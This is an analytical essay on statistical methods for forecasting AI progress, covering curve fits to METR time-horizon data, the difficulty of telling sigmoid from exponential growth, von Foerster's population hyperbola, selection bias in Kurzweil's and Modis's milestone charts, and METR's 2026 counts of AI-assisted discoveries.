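| Two components, both sigmoid | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, both flexible splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
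| Two components, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues themselves call this comparison unfair. They measured every error on the same data they used for fitting, and their two-component models have more parameters than METR's exponential. They also fitted the curves to different targets. They minimised squared error in minutes for the single sigmoid and in the logarithm of minutes for METR's exponential, but for the two-component models they maximised the probability of the observed successes and failures on individual tasks.

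In the bottom row, γ₂ is close to zero, so the model with two exponentials becomes a single exponential and could have matched METR's curve almost exactly. Yet its error is more than eight times as large. Much of the difference in error comes from what each curve was fitted to do, so the table can't be used to rank the shapes of the curves.

### Raw minutes and the implied ceiling

Because Ge and colleagues fitted the single sigmoid in raw minutes, the newest models dominate the fit. A 10% miss at 300 minutes is 30 minutes, while a 10% miss at four minutes is 0.4 minutes. Once the errors are squared, the first counts about 5,600 times as much as the second.

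A fit like this can follow the last year of data closely and still be badly wrong about everything earlier. The paper doesn't state the fit's ceiling, but we can estimate it from the models on either side of the inflection date, 6 June. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for them as 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, and doubling that puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. Using METR's higher estimate of 110 minutes for o3 would raise the ceiling only to about 3.7 hours.

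A sigmoid with a ceiling of 206 minutes that also passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes within ten minutes of GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5. But it fails to describe growth since 2019, because far below its ceiling it doubles about every 88 days and so falls much too fast going back in time. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, when Nguyen and Fithian cite an estimate of four minutes, and GPT-2 a horizon of less than a hundredth of a second, when the measured value is two seconds. These errors barely affect the squared error because they are tiny when measured in minutes.

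It also failed as a forecast. METR published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. Cotra gives that estimate as about five hours, above the 3.4-hour ceiling. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two, so this result alone could have been bad luck. But the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 12 hours, three and a half times the ceiling, and even the lower end of its 95% interval was 5.3 hours.

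The estimate for Opus 4.6 may be much too high. METR found that it drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when only private tasks are counted, and that using other reasonable success curves lowers it by up to 35%. Correcting for errors in the task times might lower it by another 30%. Applying all three reductions in full would reduce it to about 3.3 hours, just under the ceiling. But the reductions overlap, and the last two would also shorten the 2025 horizons used to calculate the ceiling.

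The results on long tasks support the same conclusion without a fitted curve. METR's set had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week. Those results come from METR's newer tasks, so the comparison is looser, but 40 hours is almost 12 times the ceiling.

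The two-component model does a little better because its plateau comes later. Ge and colleagues note that its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. That exponential, continued at the long-run pace from 162 minutes in November 2025, would reach roughly six hours by July, half of what Opus 4.6 had already reached in February.

The version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still states that the inflection point "has already passed" and mentions neither Opus model. The abstract also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, and the sigmoid's own forecasting record supports that call. In the more cautious original paper, Ge and colleagues wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile the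 forecasts were, not to produce a rigorous one of their own.

There may still be a ceiling even though this estimate of it failed. METR points out that small changes in early data can enormously shift the ceiling of a fitted sigmoid.

### Stacked S-curves

The idea behind the two-component model is sounder than the forecast. Each technology in a series can level off while overall progress continues, as long as new ones keep arriving.

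Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified case in which they multiply k sigmoids, one for each technology, with inflection points evenly spaced in time. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially, k times as fast as any one technology alone. Each technology then stops contributing as it passes its own inflection point, so overall growth slows step by step. After the last inflection point, the product can grow no more than fourfold.

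Suppose three technologies each initially double AI ability every year. Together they multiply it by eight each year, so it doubles every four months. After the first technology levels off, the doubling time is six months. After the second, it is twelve months, and after the third, growth stops. A fixed set of technologies therefore produces a curve that keeps flattening on a logarithmic axis once the first has levelled off. It doesn't produce the steady exponential that METR found over the long run, let alone the recent steepening.

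Steady growth requires a supply of new technologies. If each one makes time horizons eight times as long over 21 months, and the next begins as its gains run out, the average doubling time is seven months. On a logarithmic axis, this growth looks like a staircase with rounded steps, which is hard to tell from a straight line when there are only a few models per step. An analyst who looks only at the steep part of a step will see acceleration, while one who looks only at the top will see a plateau. Reinforcement learning may be the latest step, in which case its one-time gain is part of the long-run exponential trend.

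Growth that depends on a series of new technologies can stop if the next one doesn't arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the airspeed record as an example. Each of three or four generations of engines, beginning with propellers and turbojets, improved until it reached its limits and a better kind replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

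But the same essay warns against assuming that a trend will flatten soon just because it eventually must. Official forecasters repeatedly and wrongly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off. When the causes of a trend are unknown, the essay recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In one common form of the rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. If the AI trend is dated from 2019, it has lasted seven years, and the rule gives it a 22% chance of ending within the next two.

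Suppose a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The faster pace of AI progress dates only from about 2024, so it has an even chance of ending within two years. By this rule, the long-run exponential is much more likely to continue than the recent doubling time. But the rule is meant for near-total ignorance, and forecasters know something about the causes of AI progress, such as how many data centres companies are building and what they cost.

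## The case that the data cannot tell the curves apart

Other analysts accept neither forecast, because curves that diverge widely in the future fit the existing measurements about equally well. A curve with a ceiling looks exponential until it gets close to the ceiling, and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can look exponential for years. If these analysts are right, a long-range forecast depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chose.

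### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

Take the logistic formula, y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), with its ceiling K, early growth rate r and midpoint m. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, so dropping the 1 hardly changes the result:

y ≈ K · e^(−rm) · e^(rt)

Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve is approximately an exponential with a starting level of K · e^(−rm), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and m is the time of the midpoint. Early data can therefore determine r and that product, but not K and m separately. If the ceiling is twice as high and the midpoint comes one doubling time later, the product stays the same. Statisticians call parameters like K and m non-identifiable when many combinations of them give the same predictions.

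The table compares two logistic curves with a series that starts at 1 and doubles every period. The logistic curves also start at 1 and have almost the same early growth.

| Period | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

The ceiling of 1,000 lowers the value by 3% at period 5 and by 11% at period 7. The gap reaches a factor of two only at period 10, when the curve has just passed half its ceiling. Any logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling behaves the same way. The matching exponential is about 1 + E/K times as high as the logistic curve, where E is the exponential's value and K is the ceiling, so the ratio is two when E equals K.

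METR's interval for a single model often extends a factor of two in each direction, as large as the gap at period 10. The interval can be wider for the strongest models. On its older tasks, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Measuring many models helps less than one might expect, because the analyst must estimate the exponential's starting level and doubling time from the same data. Suppose one model comes out each period from 0 to 10, and all 11 lie exactly on the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000. The exponential that best fits their logarithms starts at 1.14 and doubles every 1.09 periods. It stays within a third of every point, so errors of up to a factor of two would easily hide the difference. By period 15, however, the exponential reaches about 16,000, while the logistic curve is at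 970.

This is one reason the sigmoid Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data could pass close to the data points for the latest models even though its ceiling was far too low.

The evidence about a curve's shape comes largely from the newest models, where METR's measurements are weakest. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, has said that people have completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions. The other lengths are estimates. Errors in these estimates would barely change the average doubling time since 2019, but Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a systematic error could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

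The fitting method can also lower the newest points when a model's results improve. METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted success curve too shallow, which lengthened the estimated horizon.

### A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data

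A reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compares several curves fitted to METR's results up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Unlike METR's two-step method, it estimates the models' abilities and the trend together, so uncertainty about each model carries over into the trend. It is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown (the prior) and uses the data to narrow that range.

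For the chance that a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b and discrimination a, the reanalysis uses the formula from item response theory, σ(a(θ − b)). It adds two assumptions:

- A task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need, plus a random amount for that task.
- A model's ability follows a trend over release dates, plus a random amount for that model.

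Tasks of the same length vary widely in how difficult they are for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult as a typical task 4.7 times as long. METR's own method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

The reanalysis fits four trends to ability. A straight line means exponential growth in time horizon. A quadratic allows the growth rate to rise, a power law allows it to rise or fall, and a saturating curve has a ceiling. The table gives the mean dates at which each trend reaches 50% horizons of one working month and 125 working years, with 95% intervals in brackets.

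| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

All four curves describe the existing data about equally well. The main score sums the log probabilities that the fitted model gives to results left out of the fit, and the four totals differ by at most about six points. The average squared difference between predicted and actual success is 0.067 for all four.

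The forecasts differ much more. The linear version has a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1). Going from one month to 125 years takes about ten and a half doublings, or nearly four years at that pace, while the quadratic needs only about two years. The forecast dates are ten months apart for the one-month mark and two years and seven months apart for 125 years. The intervals understate the uncertainty because the reanalysis treats the human task times as exact.

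The reanalysis also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the data contained practically no information about it. METR describes a similar problem with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which one setting controls how quickly doubling times shrink. Changing that setting alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and METR has little data for choosing its value.

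However, the near-equal scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The standard version of this score leaves out one result at a time. Each AI model's results on all the other tasks still give a good estimate of its ability, so a wrong trend has little effect on the score. Leaving out whole models and predicting them from earlier ones is a harder test of the trend, and Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration with that test.

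The reanalysis's main data begin roughly when METR's trend became steeper, so they can help show whether growth has kept speeding up since then, but not whether it sped up at that point. It is therefore consistent to believe that the growth rate rose in about 2024 and that nobody knows whether it is still rising.

The data do rule out some possibilities within a family of curves. The power law could have bent downward on a logarithmic axis, but the estimates favoured an upward bend. But the saturating curve fits about as well, so this result doesn't rule out a ceiling.

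### Older models and the 80% horizon

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the four curves would probably fit the earlier trend badly. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit best over the whole period.

The updated version of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* includes a fit to all the models, in which the scores were even closer, within about three points of one another. The older models created a visible kink that a single smooth curve had trouble fitting, so the extra data were stronger evidence against all four shapes than for any one of them.

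Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, then fitted a line with a breakpoint and allowed for errors in the human times. The breakpoint fell in early 2024, and the line was more than seven times as steep after it as before. When Korenblit combined the bent line with a straight one to best predict left-out data, the bent line got 64% of the weight. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win" because the two fitted almost equally well.

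METR's staff also disputed the reanalysis's claim that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The disagreement depends on which of two definitions of an 80% horizon is used. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, while the "marginal" horizon is based on a randomly chosen task of that length.

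The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the success rate by more than easy ones raise it. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance on a typical two-hour task. If a equals 1, and half the real two-hour tasks are two units easier on the θ − b scale and half are two units harder, its chances are 97% on the easier tasks and 35% on the harder ones. The average is 66%, so the AI's marginal 80% horizon is less than two hours. At a 50% success rate, the two effects cancel and both definitions give the same horizon.

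The reanalysis originally treated METR's figure as a typical horizon. Kwa replied that the figure is closer to a marginal horizon because METR fits its success curve to all the tasks at each length. The reanalysis's author conceded that the description was wrong. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and five for the marginal one.

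Barry agreed that the marginal definition is the right one, but used a different Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. If a researcher guesses that a one-hour task takes five hours, the task will look like an unusually easy five-hour task. Such errors make tasks of the same length look more varied in difficulty than they are, which shortens the marginal horizon.

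METR's 80% horizon is a poor check on the shape of the 50% trend, since both horizons come from the same fitted success curve. METR's formula gives the 80% horizon as h · (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. METR warns that doing better on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the two ends of the curve aren't fitted separately.

The choice of definition also affects long-range forecasts less than the choice of curve does. In the reanalysis, switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays the forecast date for an 80% horizon of 125 years by 20 months on the linear trend and ten months on the quadratic. Switching from the quadratic to the linear trend delays it by almost three years under the typical definition and more than three and a half years under the marginal one.

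### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

The history of world population shows how long a curve can fit well before its forecast fails. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted this formula, in which N is the number of people and t is the year:

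N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, and they gave the date as Friday 13 November.

They chose a hyperbola because they thought a larger human population might grow faster. Crowding slows population growth in most species, but they argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might improve living conditions. If the growth rate per person is proportional to the population, then dN/dt = aN², and the solution is a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, very close to the 0.99 in their formula.

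The precision of the date was partly a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that November 13 was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that, using the same formula and the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have been wrong by 300 years, Elizabeth I by 110 and Napoleon by 30. All these margins assume that the hyperbola is the right curve.

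According to two accounts, the forecast did well for more than thirty years, though they differ slightly on when it failed. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was ahead of the formula's schedule in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) dates the start of the shortfall to around 1993.

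The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. The formula required annual growth to rise from about 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990, but according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. Population still stayed close to the curve for decades because it started slightly above it and grew faster than the formula required during the 1960s. A chart of total population would therefore have seemed to confirm the hyperbola long after the growth rate stopped rising.

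The formula gives about 205 billion people for the beginning of 2026. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the real figure at about 8.3 billion. Cohen attributes the gap to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. No one could have told from the 24 population estimates when that would happen.

Even people who accept the curve can disagree about what the date when it becomes infinite means. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, calls the formula an almost perfect description of past population growth. But Korotayev thinks that date is better understood as an inflection point, after which development will slow.

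### A hyperbola fitted to time horizons

In 2025, a LessWrong post applied the same idea to METR's data up to GPT-5. It used the formula H = C / (t₀ − t)^q, where H is the time horizon, t₀ is the date at which H becomes infinite, and q controls how abruptly that happens. The post reported that the ordinary hyperbola (q = 1) had a third of the exponential's mean squared error, and that higher values of q had even lower errors.

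The date depended heavily on q:

| q | Date at which the horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The post favored q values of 3 or less, partly by analogy with physics. All three of those dates have passed, and AI systems still have finite time horizons.

Another user, gjm, found that the comparison was invalid. The post had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, but had judged both by their errors on the horizons. This favoured the hyperbola, which had been fitted to minimise exactly those errors. The exponential had been fitted to minimise errors in the logarithms, so it could miss the newest, longest horizons by a wide margin.

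When gjm fitted the exponential to the horizons themselves, its total error fell from 1.29 to 0.107. The hyperbola with q equal to 2 had an error of 0.209, about twice as large. Fitting that hyperbola to the logarithms instead raised its error to about 6.9. The post's author accepted the correction and added a notice to the post.

If t₀ moves further away in proportion as q rises, the formula approaches an exponential, for the same reason that (1 − x/q)^(−q) approaches e^x. The post's fits kept improving until q reached about 40, far above the values it presented as realistic. The best-fitting curves in the family were therefore close to exponential.

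The corrected comparison removes the post's evidence for a hyperbola, but it doesn't establish that growth is exponential. gjm also fitted a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. It looked almost the same as the plain exponential and had a similar error, but it predicted much faster growth. A sigmoid looked just as good and predicted much slower growth. Its error was lower, partly because it has extra parameters.

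## How the choice of milestones affects the trend

Anyone fitting a trend to the history of progress must first choose which events to count. The best-known example of such a trend is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It plots major events in evolution and technology, with how long ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next listed event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points form a nearly straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking towards the present. Kurzweil reads the line as evidence that change has been speeding up for billions of years.

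Korotayev, who later reanalysed the charts, could not find the source of the events in the original version. To address the suspicion that he had picked events to fit the line, Kurzweil drew a second version from 15 lists compiled by others, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points again formed a straight line. Another version uses 27 "canonical milestones", from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet, compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis.

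### Why the points fall on a line

Let t be an event's age and g the gap to the next event. The next event has already happened, so its age, t − g, can't be negative, which means g can't exceed t. On a plot of gap against age, every point therefore lies on or below the line g = t. An event ten years old can't have a gap of a century, however slowly the world is changing.

Now suppose that the compiler lists events ever more densely towards the present, so that each event is a fixed fraction r as old as the one before. The next event's age is then rt, and the gap is:

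g = t − rt = (1 − r)t

Taking logarithms gives:

log g = log t + log(1 − r)

This is a straight line with a slope of 1, parallel to the diagonal and a little below it. The derivation makes no assumption about the actual rate of change. A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), reaches the same result from the way people draw timelines. To cover a vast period and still include recent events that readers care about, people often use a scale marked in powers of ten and spread the events evenly along it.

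To see how strong the effect is, suppose a world-changing event has happened exactly once a century for 102,400 years, for a total of 1,024 events. Someone compiling a list of milestones keeps only 11 of them, those that happened 100, 200, 400 years ago and so on, doubling up to 102,400 years. The table shows some of the gaps between them.

| Age of event | Gap on the short list | Gap on the full list |
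|---|---|---|
| 102,400 years | 51,200 years | 100 years |
| 12,800 years | 6,400 years | 100 years |
| 1,600 years | 800 years | 100 years |
| 200 years | 100 years | 100 years |

The short list gives a perfect line of slope 1, even though the rate of change was constant. The full list gives a flat line, so the chart can show steady change when the list is complete. Someone compiling the list who kept only every hundredth event would also get a flat line, at 10,000 years.

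A short list of milestones that covers a very long period rarely gives a flat line. Modis's milestones run from 10 billion years ago to 1995. If they were evenly spaced, they would be about 385 million years apart, and the Internet would be the only human achievement among them. Instead, 15 of the 27 fall within the last 555,000 years. The decision to give both the galaxy and modern technology a fair share of the 27 entries determines most of the slope.

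The real list is very close to the invented one. Except for the last entry, each milestone is between a quarter and two-thirds as old as the one before it. The rule that every gap is about 53% of the milestone's age accounts for more than 99.8% of the variation in the logarithms of the gaps.

These charts also leave out the gap since the latest milestone, because its full length isn't known yet. This is a form of right truncation. Even an unusually long lull doesn't appear on the chart until another milestone ends it.

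### Extending the line to the present

The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that revolutionary inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. A line of slope 1 must give this result because the gap to the next event is a fixed share of an event's age. An event one month old must have a successor within weeks, and an event one day old must have one within hours.

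In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on the blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that on a chart of this kind, the explosion always appears to be happening around the time the chart is drawn. Someone who drew the chart in the same way a century earlier would have put the explosion a century earlier.

In *Postscript Re* (2001), an earlier criticism, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier points out that the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights movement and the movements that quickly followed it seem to form an accelerating series, which would have reached its singularity in about 1969. He also shows that choosing different events can reverse a trend. Sputnik, the Apollo missions, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions suggest that space exploration is winding down. Lanier doesn't think that conclusion is sound, but he considers the reasoning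 essentially the same as Kurzweil's.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that the line can't be extended, calling Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a logarithmic axis of time before the present can't continue into the future. A forecast needs a linear time axis and reasons to think the trend will not run into a limit. The book has a separate chart of that kind, which shows how long people took to adopt communication technologies. According to Kurzweil, the log-log charts are meant only to show that the pace of change has accelerated in the past.

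That reply addresses the forecast but not the choice of events. The short list produces the same line in the invented history, even though that history contains no acceleration, so the line alone can't support even Kurzweil's more modest claim.

Kelly's argument concerns only rates of change, as a reader of a republished version of the essay objected. Society could still reorganise suddenly on a particular date, even if nothing about that date stands out on a smooth curve.

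### Whether pooling many lists removes the bias

Pooling helps with errors that differ between compilers. If one list dates an event too early and another too late, the average will probably be closer to the truth. But pooling can't remove a bias that all the compilers share. If 15 people use different values of r in the formula above, each list gives a line of slope 1 at a slightly different height, and averaging the lines gives another line of slope 1. The pooled line has less scatter, so it looks like stronger evidence even though the bias is unchanged.

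It matters that the compilers live at about the same time. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 looking back at Western book printing (about 1444), the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If each interval is half as long as the one before, the series converges in about 1540. Schmidhuber suggests that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past, so that the last two lifetimes, the two before them and the four before those all get the same space. He presents a similar list of breakthroughs converging in about 2040, and warns that he was born in 1963 and so has a personal reason to find that date attractive.

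Pooling several milestone lists can still leave the most recent part of the trend, where any acceleration would be most dramatic, largely dependent on one person's choices. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined 302 dates from 13 lists. Twelve of the lists came from other sources, but of these only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis considered its dates distorted by its calendar format. Modis added the thirteenth list partly to fill that gap.

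Modis then sorted the dates into time intervals that grew longer towards the past and turned the events in each interval into one milestone. The intervals aren't arbitrary, because Modis chose them after seeing clusters in the data, so that each held one cluster. But if every interval is about twice as long as the one after it, one milestone per interval gives gaps roughly proportional to age. The method therefore builds the slope into the final list by giving a cluster spread over a billion years the same weight as one spread over a few decades.

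*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) used a newer set of 128 events, and again used intervals that grew longer towards the past. Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, but most of the data come from four lists. One list has 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked and edited. It adds little independent evidence, because ChatGPT's choice of events reflects the same modern writing that shaped the other lists.

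Modis takes the objection seriously and quotes an earlier passage of his own suggesting that fading memory alone could explain the whole pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either. He gives two reasons to trust the milestones anyway. The most important events should survive in memory, and the fitted curve depends mainly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onward, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything so important.

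I would expect the second reason to carry more weight, but forgetting an event is different from merging it into a larger one. Isaac Newton is still famous, yet the list has no milestone between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, a gap of 287 years in the version with rounded dates. For the twentieth century, it lists modern physics, the group of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, and the Internet as separate milestones. Someone compiling the list in 1750 would surely have divided the preceding centuries into more milestones.

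### Opposite forecasts from similar milestones

Modis and Kurzweil draw opposite conclusions from these dates. Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and treats all milestones as equally important. The complexity each one adds is therefore inversely proportional to the gap that follows it, so any bias in the gaps also biases the complexity estimates.

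In 2002, Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the milestones, using each milestone's position in the list instead of its date. The exponential curve gave future gaps of 13.4 years, 6.3 years, 3 years and so on. Each gap is a little under half the one before, and all of them together add up to only about 25 years, so a curve that is exponential in milestone number is hyperbolic in calendar time. The logistic curve fitted somewhat better and gave a next gap of 38 years, with complexity growing more slowly from then on.

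Twenty years after *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis pointed out in an update that none of the milestones the exponential had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The logistic curve had predicted one in about 2033. Modis has since counted the arrival of AI in 2023 as that milestone. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) concludes that complexity may now be at its peak, with the next milestone due in about 2050.

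This conclusion is as sensitive to the choice of events as Kurzweil's. The peak depends mostly on the last four gaps, which are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. Modis puts social media in the same 2023 milestone as AI. If Facebook's launch in 2004 counted as a separate milestone, the 28-year gap would split into gaps of 9 and 19 years. The complexity credited to the Internet would triple, and the apparent levelling-off would become a steep rise.

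Korotayev makes the best case that the pattern is real. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list at almost the same time as Modis, without knowing of Modis's work. The two had no source in common, and Panov relied mostly on Russian science. Their lists differ in length and agree closely on the name and date of only one event. Yet Korotayev found that almost the same hyperbola describes both:

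| List | Milestones per year, x years before the singularity | Fitted singularity | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2.054 / x^1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 1.886 / x^1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Korotayev had strong doubts about both lists at first, and took them seriously only after seeing this agreement. The curves also have the same form as von Foerster's formula for world population.

However, the trap would produce the same hyperbola. If each gap is half the event's age, milestones arrive at a rate of 2/x per year, where x is the time before the list was compiled. The short list from the invented history fits that formula exactly, even though the true rate of change in that history was constant. Korotayev's numerators of 2.05 and 1.89 are close to 2, and both fitted dates are within about 30 years of when Modis and Panov made their lists. Their use of independent sources doesn't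 rule out this explanation, because both looked back over billions of years from the same moment.

The R-squared values also make the fitted date look more certain than it is. Panov used a different method on the same list and got 2004. Moving the date by a few decades hardly changes the fit to events that are thousands or billions of years old, so only the last few entries can determine the date.

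History may still have accelerated. Even if the rate of breakthroughs per person stayed constant, breakthroughs would become more frequent as population grew. The blogger behind the 2006 post had earlier proposed a rate of two per century per billion people, which gives one a century for a population of 500 million and 12 a century for six billion. The post suggests that population growth and selective listing may both have shaped the milestones, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Population figures and other direct measurements are therefore better evidence for long-run acceleration than lists of great events.

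### Counting AI discoveries

Lists of AI breakthroughs have the same problem over months instead of millennia, because laboratories and journalists publicise new results and soon forget older ones. In August 2026, METR tried to avoid this in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush. They checked whether the total number of discoveries in a field was growing at a different pace, whether or not anyone credited AI. They chose January 2026 as a possible breakpoint, when the effects of AI might become visible, and did not estimate that date from the data. AI agents collected and analysed the figures, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

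Reported software vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers could exploit) rose most sharply. The table's fourth column scales the 2026 count up to a full year.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 (42%) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 (46%) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 (11%) |
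| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 (1.3%) |

Part of this rise may come from more searching. If three times as many people look for flaws and each finds as many as before, the count triples without anyone getting better at finding them. METR notes that spending has surged, and that Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for using its Mythos Preview model to find and fix vulnerabilities. The AI labels don't distinguish these causes either, because 14 of the 15 marked reports for cURL show only that the finder worked for an AI security company, and many of Microsoft's unmarked reports could have involved AI.

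Trivial reports could also inflate the count, but they can't explain the whole increase. In cURL, the number of flaws rated above low severity rose from two in 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. Across the sources that rate severity, the more serious categories also grew, though generally more slowly. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of vulnerabilities attackers are known to have exploited rose 10% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, compared with 45% for all reported vulnerabilities. Attackers often exploit a vulnerability months or years after it is disclosed, so the smaller figure may still catch up.

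Even a real surge in discoveries doesn't show that AI ability has accelerated. Suppose that finding a typical flaw takes an expert eight hours, and that AI time horizons double at a constant rate. AI would find few flaws until its horizon approached eight hours, and then a great many within a year or so, even though the doubling time hadn't changed.

Mathematics shows some acceleration, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to a large online archive of research papers rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. But this is a count of papers, and AI makes papers easier to write as well as theorems easier to prove. For problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, METR had to infer the date of each solution from the year of a cited paper. The resulting series rises in 2024 and again in 2026. AI explains many of the 2026 solutions, but METR has no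 good explanation for the 2024 rise.

Lists of problems fixed in advance are better protected against recency bias, because nobody can add a problem after seeing that AI has solved it. But they provide few events to fit a trend to. Mathematicians solved 13 of the problems on Ben Green's list of 100 from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. In about the first eight months after Green revised the list in December 2025, three more results followed, two of them with AI. This count treats half of a two-part problem as one result. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, there would be about a one-in-eight chance of seeing three or more in that time.

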